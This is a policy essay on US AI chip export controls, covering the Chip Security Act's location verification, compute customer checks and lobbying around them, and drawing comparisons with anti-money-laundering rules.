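Suppose a reseller has an order for 1,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 each. The sale is worth $30 million, and the largest fine is $60 million. If the reseller earns 10 percent, or $3 million, it should refuse the order once the two chances multiplied together exceed 5 percent. A chip maker that earns 60 percent on the same order, or $18 million, could accept up to 30 percent. Small sellers would therefore turn away more innocent customers who look suspicious, as banks did with money transmitters.

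### How a location check works

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and a group of House members followed six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). *Chip Security Act* (2025), the first version, published by Representative Huizenga's office, gave the commerce secretary 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips. A revised draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), offered several ways to comply. An exporter could have someone count the chips on site, a company headquartered in the United States could certify that it still controlled them, or the chips could respond to signals from trusted servers.

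ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) explains the signal method. Each chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server times the round trip. Data in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

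If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay its reply but not speed it up.

A chip can also reply late even when it is where its owner says it is. If a busy network stretches the reply time to 30 milliseconds, the test shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes Shenzhen. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes many of these false alarms, but not those caused by an indirect cable route.

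A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The exporter would notice the lost contact but would not learn where the chip had gone, and the chip would still work in China. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, stresses in reply to critics that the bill does not require a kill switch to disable the chip.

Location checks also miss remote access. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips in Malaysia, every chip is where it should be. So if tracking makes smuggling harder, renting becomes more attractive, which strengthens the argument for checking customers.

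### Who wants more monitoring

GeoComply sells location checks to companies such as the betting firm FanDuel, and now markets them for export controls too. It wrote its February 2026 report with the American Security Fund (ASF), a non-profit advocacy group. They urged Congress to pass the bill, citing finance as a precedent. American authorities have fined financial firms billions of dollars for serving people in sanctioned countries, and sanctions officials recommend location data as a safeguard. They also predicted that Chinese progress with American chips would make Congress want stronger controls, "which will, in turn, bolster the need for location verification". Wendel told investors much the same about regulation and demand for AML certificates.

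In June 2026 six tracking companies, including GeoComply, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill to mandate location tracking for AI chips. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* notes that these companies would probably benefit from it. They argued that chip makers would benefit too, through faster export approvals and larger deals. The letter is good evidence of what the vendors want, but weak evidence that they influenced the bill, which was already a year old and had been approved 42 to 0 by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March.

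If the bill passes, there may be a better test of vendors' influence. Nvidia made its own tracking software available free to its data centre customers in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). That leaves outside vendors with less to sell, unless the Commerce Department decides that a chip maker can't be trusted to check its own customers. There is a reasonable argument for independent checks, but if the department added them to its final rule only after vendors had asked, that would be much better evidence of influence than the letter.

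Firms that sell identity checks to banks would probably support compute KYC. They could sell their checks to cloud providers with few changes, since the questions about a customer's directors and owners are nearly the same.

In Congress, advocates rely heavily on smuggling cases. The House Select Committee on China, in *Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*, presented one as the reason to pass the act, and the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* repeated the committee's description of a case as a "wake-up call". One case in March 2026 involved $2.5 billion worth of chips. That month, the bill's lead sponsors asked the commerce secretary to start applying parts of the bill before it became law. In their letter, published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), they argued that smugglers' tricks in past cases showed the need for new methods.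 This fits Judge and Kashyap's account of AML, in which lawmakers hear about loopholes because loopholes produce criminal cases.

Advocacy groups support the bill for different reasons:

- FDD Action (2026), a national security group, points to a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on AI risks, accuses Nvidia of denying that its chips reach the Chinese military.
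- The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that tracking would let American companies export more, because officials could trust that chips stayed with their buyers.

These groups have no obvious product to sell. They fill the same role as anti-corruption campaigners in AML, and they show that people can support the same measure while disagreeing about its purpose. If tracking worked and exports rose sharply, the Foundation for American Innovation would call it a success, while someone who wanted to slow AI development might not.

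The large American cloud firms might benefit from the checks, because fixed costs would be less of a burden for them than for smaller rivals, as in banking. The rules are also more lenient for American firms. The November rule exempts chips going to American-headquartered companies in the five countries it singles out, and the July 2025 draft let American-headquartered companies certify their own chips.

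There may be good security reasons for this, since American courts and regulators can reach an American company more easily than a foreign one. Some suspect lobbying. The full title of SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* accuses Microsoft of "regulatory capture" over the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, meaning that it bent the rule to its own advantage. But a company can benefit from an exemption without having asked for it.

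The Commerce Department has been a less eager supporter than the Treasury was in the early days of AML. Senators had to press it to use powers it already had, and its export bureau is short of staff, according to ASF and GeoComply. Lawyers have more work whatever the department does. When the November rule appeared, Morrison Foerster advised data centres, cloud firms and chip designers to promptly reassess their customer checks, contracts and supply chains.

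### Who objects

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, strongly opposed the Chip Security Act, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who works on the bill's technical details, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, his account weakens the association's technical objection.

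The possible loss of foreign customers' trust is a more convincing objection. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the tracking bills appear to have added to their suspicion. Nvidia fears losing sales if buyers think the US government can monitor or disable its products. Buyers in Brazil or the Gulf may have this worry even if the bill forbids a kill switch.

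Some security specialists object as well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a device from the 1990s that encrypted phone calls but gave the US government a way to listen in. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip. Only one commercial phone used it, and the government abandoned the idea. A location check is less dangerous than a way to read messages, but any added software that connects to an outside server can contain mistakes, and buyers who distrust it can't easily inspect it.

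Host countries have already helped defeat one measure. Morrison Foerster reports that the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and American partners and allies. The November rule is narrower, but data centres in the five countries it singles out would lose business if Chinese customers left, and those countries can still comment on the rule.

Fixed costs would hurt smaller cloud companies most. "Neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, also depend on Nvidia for their supply, so they may not be able to object effectively.

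Civil liberties groups have less reason to oppose checks on fifty large companies than checks on everyone who rents a server. Judge and Kashyap recount that the American Civil Liberties Union and the banking industry challenged the Bank Secrecy Act in court soon after Congress passed it. In split decisions in the 1970s, the Supreme Court upheld the Treasury's broad powers and found that the law protected private information well enough. Bank records revealed much less about a person then, and the court has since refused to apply its reasoning from those cases to mobile phone location records. It is therefore uncertain how the court would treat detailed records of what someone did with rented chips.

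### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's tracking software was optional when the company described it in December 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to use it. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track chips for US government audits.

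Nvidia therefore made a voluntary tool compulsory for some customers within a year, before Congress had passed anything. This resembles the regulatory creep that Tsingou found in banks, although here a supplier imposed the duty on its customers while senators were investigating the company. Nvidia may have hoped to prevent a stricter law, or to reassure the officials who decide on its licences.

The change also gives Nvidia, the largest opponent, a reason to defend one version of the checks. If the department accepted Nvidia's software as proof of location, rival chip makers would have to build something similar, and customers who had installed Nvidia's version would find it harder to switch. Nvidia gives the software away, but the department's acceptance of it could protect the company's chip sales.

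Nvidia has fought other controls hard. Senator Jim Banks said at a hearing on December 3 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill. That is about 0.2 percent of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia made from its less advanced chips in China in one recent quarter, so it could afford to spend as much every year. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia kept a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Banks complained that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, now claimed to be in favour. Huang also accepted at the hearing that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

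### Closing a gap or repeating the pattern

The United States has repeatedly widened its controls on AI chips since October 2022, usually because Chinese companies found ways around them. By January 2025, SemiAnalysis had described three: traders were re-exporting restricted chips from countries without restrictions, chip makers had legally shipped over a million slightly weaker chips designed for China, and companies such as ByteDance were renting the best chips abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was closing another gap that had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy chips. In November it added the rule on remote access.

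Congress may go further. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, Faisal reports, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed on December 3. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require chips to be tracked, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make them.

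The official argument is familiar from AML. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its November rule is designed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Representative Neal made the same argument in 1994 about launderers using money transmitters. A scandal also seems to have affected the timing. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) links the rule to the suspicion that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. But officials had been working on the rule for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested it could help the department answer its critics. The Treasury's 2016 rule on company owners, finished soon after the Panama Papers, had a similar history.

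Even so, the case for closing this gap was stronger than Neal's. Judge and Kashyap cite a method by Michael Freeman and Moyara Ruehsen for comparing ways of moving illicit money by volume, risk of detection, simplicity, cost and speed. The same criteria can be applied to chips. Smuggling 1,000 chips requires false papers, shipping and a data centre in China, and people have been taken to court for it, whereas until November renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia required only a contract. An export ban that doesn't cover renting mostly changes where the chips are rather than who uses them.

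Suppose a Chinese developer can rent American chips abroad for $3 an hour, while smuggled chips cost the equivalent of $4.50 and Chinese chips doing the same work cost $6. Closing the rental market raises the developer's cost by half, to $4.50. Stopping smuggling as well raises it to $6, double the original cost. After that, no check on American chips can raise it further, because the developer will use Chinese ones. Supplies of smuggled and Chinese chips are limited, so the developer may not get as many as it wants at any price.

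Some evidence suggests that the controls work to some extent. NBC News reports that Chinese AI companies often name a shortage of chips as their main obstacle. They may have other reasons to say so, but there is no comparable testimony from criminals about AML rules. But ASF and GeoComply cite an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smuggled chips may provide up to 40 percent of the computing power China uses to train AI. That is the top of a range, and the true share could be far lower, but customer checks at foreign data centres would not affect any of the computing power from smuggled chips.

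In its announcement, the bureau did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting abroad, so it will be hard to tell how much the rule has reduced those rentals. The same thing happened with anti-money-laundering rules.

Officials have also been more willing to narrow these controls than the AML rules. In 2026 they made it easier to sell H200s to China and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The remote access rule is best understood as a justified step to close a gap. If the government also closes the gap for Chinese data centres inside the United States, it should first find out what happened to total Chinese computing power after November 2026. If it acts without checking, the controls will resemble the AML rules much more closely.

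### Would the checks be hard to remove?

Compute checks would probably be easier to repeal than AML rules. The companies that would pay for the checks have lobbyists and have already helped defeat the Diffusion Rule. They can say exactly how much a check costs them in lost sales, whereas a bank customer can't tell how much of her fees goes to AML. Supporters of compute checks also depend on them less, because GeoComply has other customers and an advocacy group that loses this argument can work on another bill.

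But secrecy could keep a useless check in place for a long time. If an official says that the checks stopped a dangerous project and that the details are classified, outsiders can't tell whether this is true or whether the project would have failed anyway. Banks at least publish complaints about how rarely the police follow up on their reports, whereas a cloud provider that reports to an intelligence agency may never learn what happened to its reports.

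Fear of a single disaster makes this harder to correct. Suppose an official believes that a check has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The check is then worth $100 million a year. If the true chance is 1 in a million, it is worth only $1 million. Ten years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right, because even without the check, the probability of ten such years is about 99.9 percent in the first case and 99.999 percent in the second. The official does know that she will get the blame if she drops the check and something goes wrong, and that nobody will blame her for keeping it.

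The ownership register was easy to end partly because officials could act without Congress. Moving the controls into a law would also stop officials from ending them that way, unless Congress let officials grant exemptions, as it did with the register.

For now, no compliance profession exists for compute checks, and that probably outweighs these dangers. That could change if the checks spread from a few large customers to everyone who rents a server, because thousands of providers would then need staff, software and training. Narrow checks could still survive without working, but more because of secrecy and fear than because anyone made money from them.

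### Design choices that would make failure easier to see

Judge and Kashyap offer eight principles for reforming AML, and several apply even better to a system that governments haven't built yet. One is that anyone proposing a patch should also consider rebuilding the system, even if rebuilding makes it less effective for a while. Another is to count lost flexibility as a drawback. They also want governments to concentrate on the largest gap, work with other countries, and choose whichever method does least harm to privacy and access. These principles are reasons to decide beforehand how officials would recognise a bad check, rather than reasons to have fewer checks.

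The law should name an outcome measure, a number that ought to change if the checks work. For a general identification scheme, this could be the share of known large projects whose developers appeared in reports before the projects became known. For the export rule, it could be an estimate of the total computing power available to restricted companies. The government would have to pay analysts and publish a figure that might embarrass it, and China might learn from the figure how much the United States knows. Publishing a range a year late would reduce that risk. The AML system had no such measure for the registration of money transmitters, and when inspectors reviewed it a decade after Congress ordered it, FinCEN could offer only anecdotes.

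GAO or a similar independent body could examine the classified evidence and publish its conclusions. Ten reviewers at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, and they would need time to get security clearances. They should have no plans to work for the export bureau or its vendors. AML has relied mostly on evaluations by the FATF, whose assessors tend to come from the system they assess. The reviewers should also compare the checks with other ways of spending the money, because a government that makes companies pay has little reason to ask whether its own staff could do the job more cheaply. Judge and Kashyap note that FinCEN's whole budget in 2022 was under $200 million. Even the lowest estimate of American compliance costs is about 18 times that. If the export bureau lacks inspectors, hiring another hundred might catch more smugglers than requiring every data centre to fill in a new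 form.

The checks could expire after four years unless Congress renewed them, with the evaluation due six months before the vote. This would create uncertainty for data centres, which sign long contracts, and a restricted company might wait for the rule to lapse. Congress might also renew the checks without reading the evaluation, though it would at least have to vote. The 18-month ban in the AI Overwatch Act is a minimum, which does more to protect the ban from early repeal than to make anyone reconsider it. The Bank Secrecy Act has no expiry date, so supporters of its reporting rules have never had to win a vote to keep them.

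A customer now needs 758 H200s to cross the November rule's threshold. If chips eight times as fast become standard, 95 of them will be enough, and the rule will reach much smaller customers without anyone deciding to extend it. Raising the threshold automatically would prevent this, but could also exempt dangerous projects as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Requiring the threshold to be reset every two years is safer than using a formula, though it would take some staff time and make planning harder for companies. Congress and the Treasury adopted neither approach for the $10,000 threshold on cash reports.

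The Chip Security Act would make chip makers report credible information about diversion. The word "credible" should screen out weak reports, but a company afraid of penalties might send them anyway. If servers checked a million chips once a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would raise 365,000 false alarms a year. A fee of $1,000 for each report beyond an agreed number, like the fee Takáts proposed for banks, would make companies investigate alarms before passing them on. It could also discourage a small provider from sending an important report, so the first few each year should be free. A scheme with only fifty reports a year needs no fee. American banks and other firms pay no such fee, and they file millions of suspicious activity reports a year.

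**Limits on reuse.** Egan and Heim's scheme would collect the nationalities and home addresses of key staff at AI companies. Immigration officers, tax inspectors and trade negotiators might find such a list useful. Judge and Kashyap suggest starting from the protection that similar information, such as medical records, already gets elsewhere, and making officials justify any weaker standard. A strict limit could prevent valuable reuse, such as FinCEN's search of AML records for Russian oligarchs after the invasion of Ukraine. A looser limit would let Congress vote to approve each new purpose. If the Bank Secrecy Act had contained that limit, the president would have needed Congress's approval in May 2026 before extending banks' customer checks to immigration.
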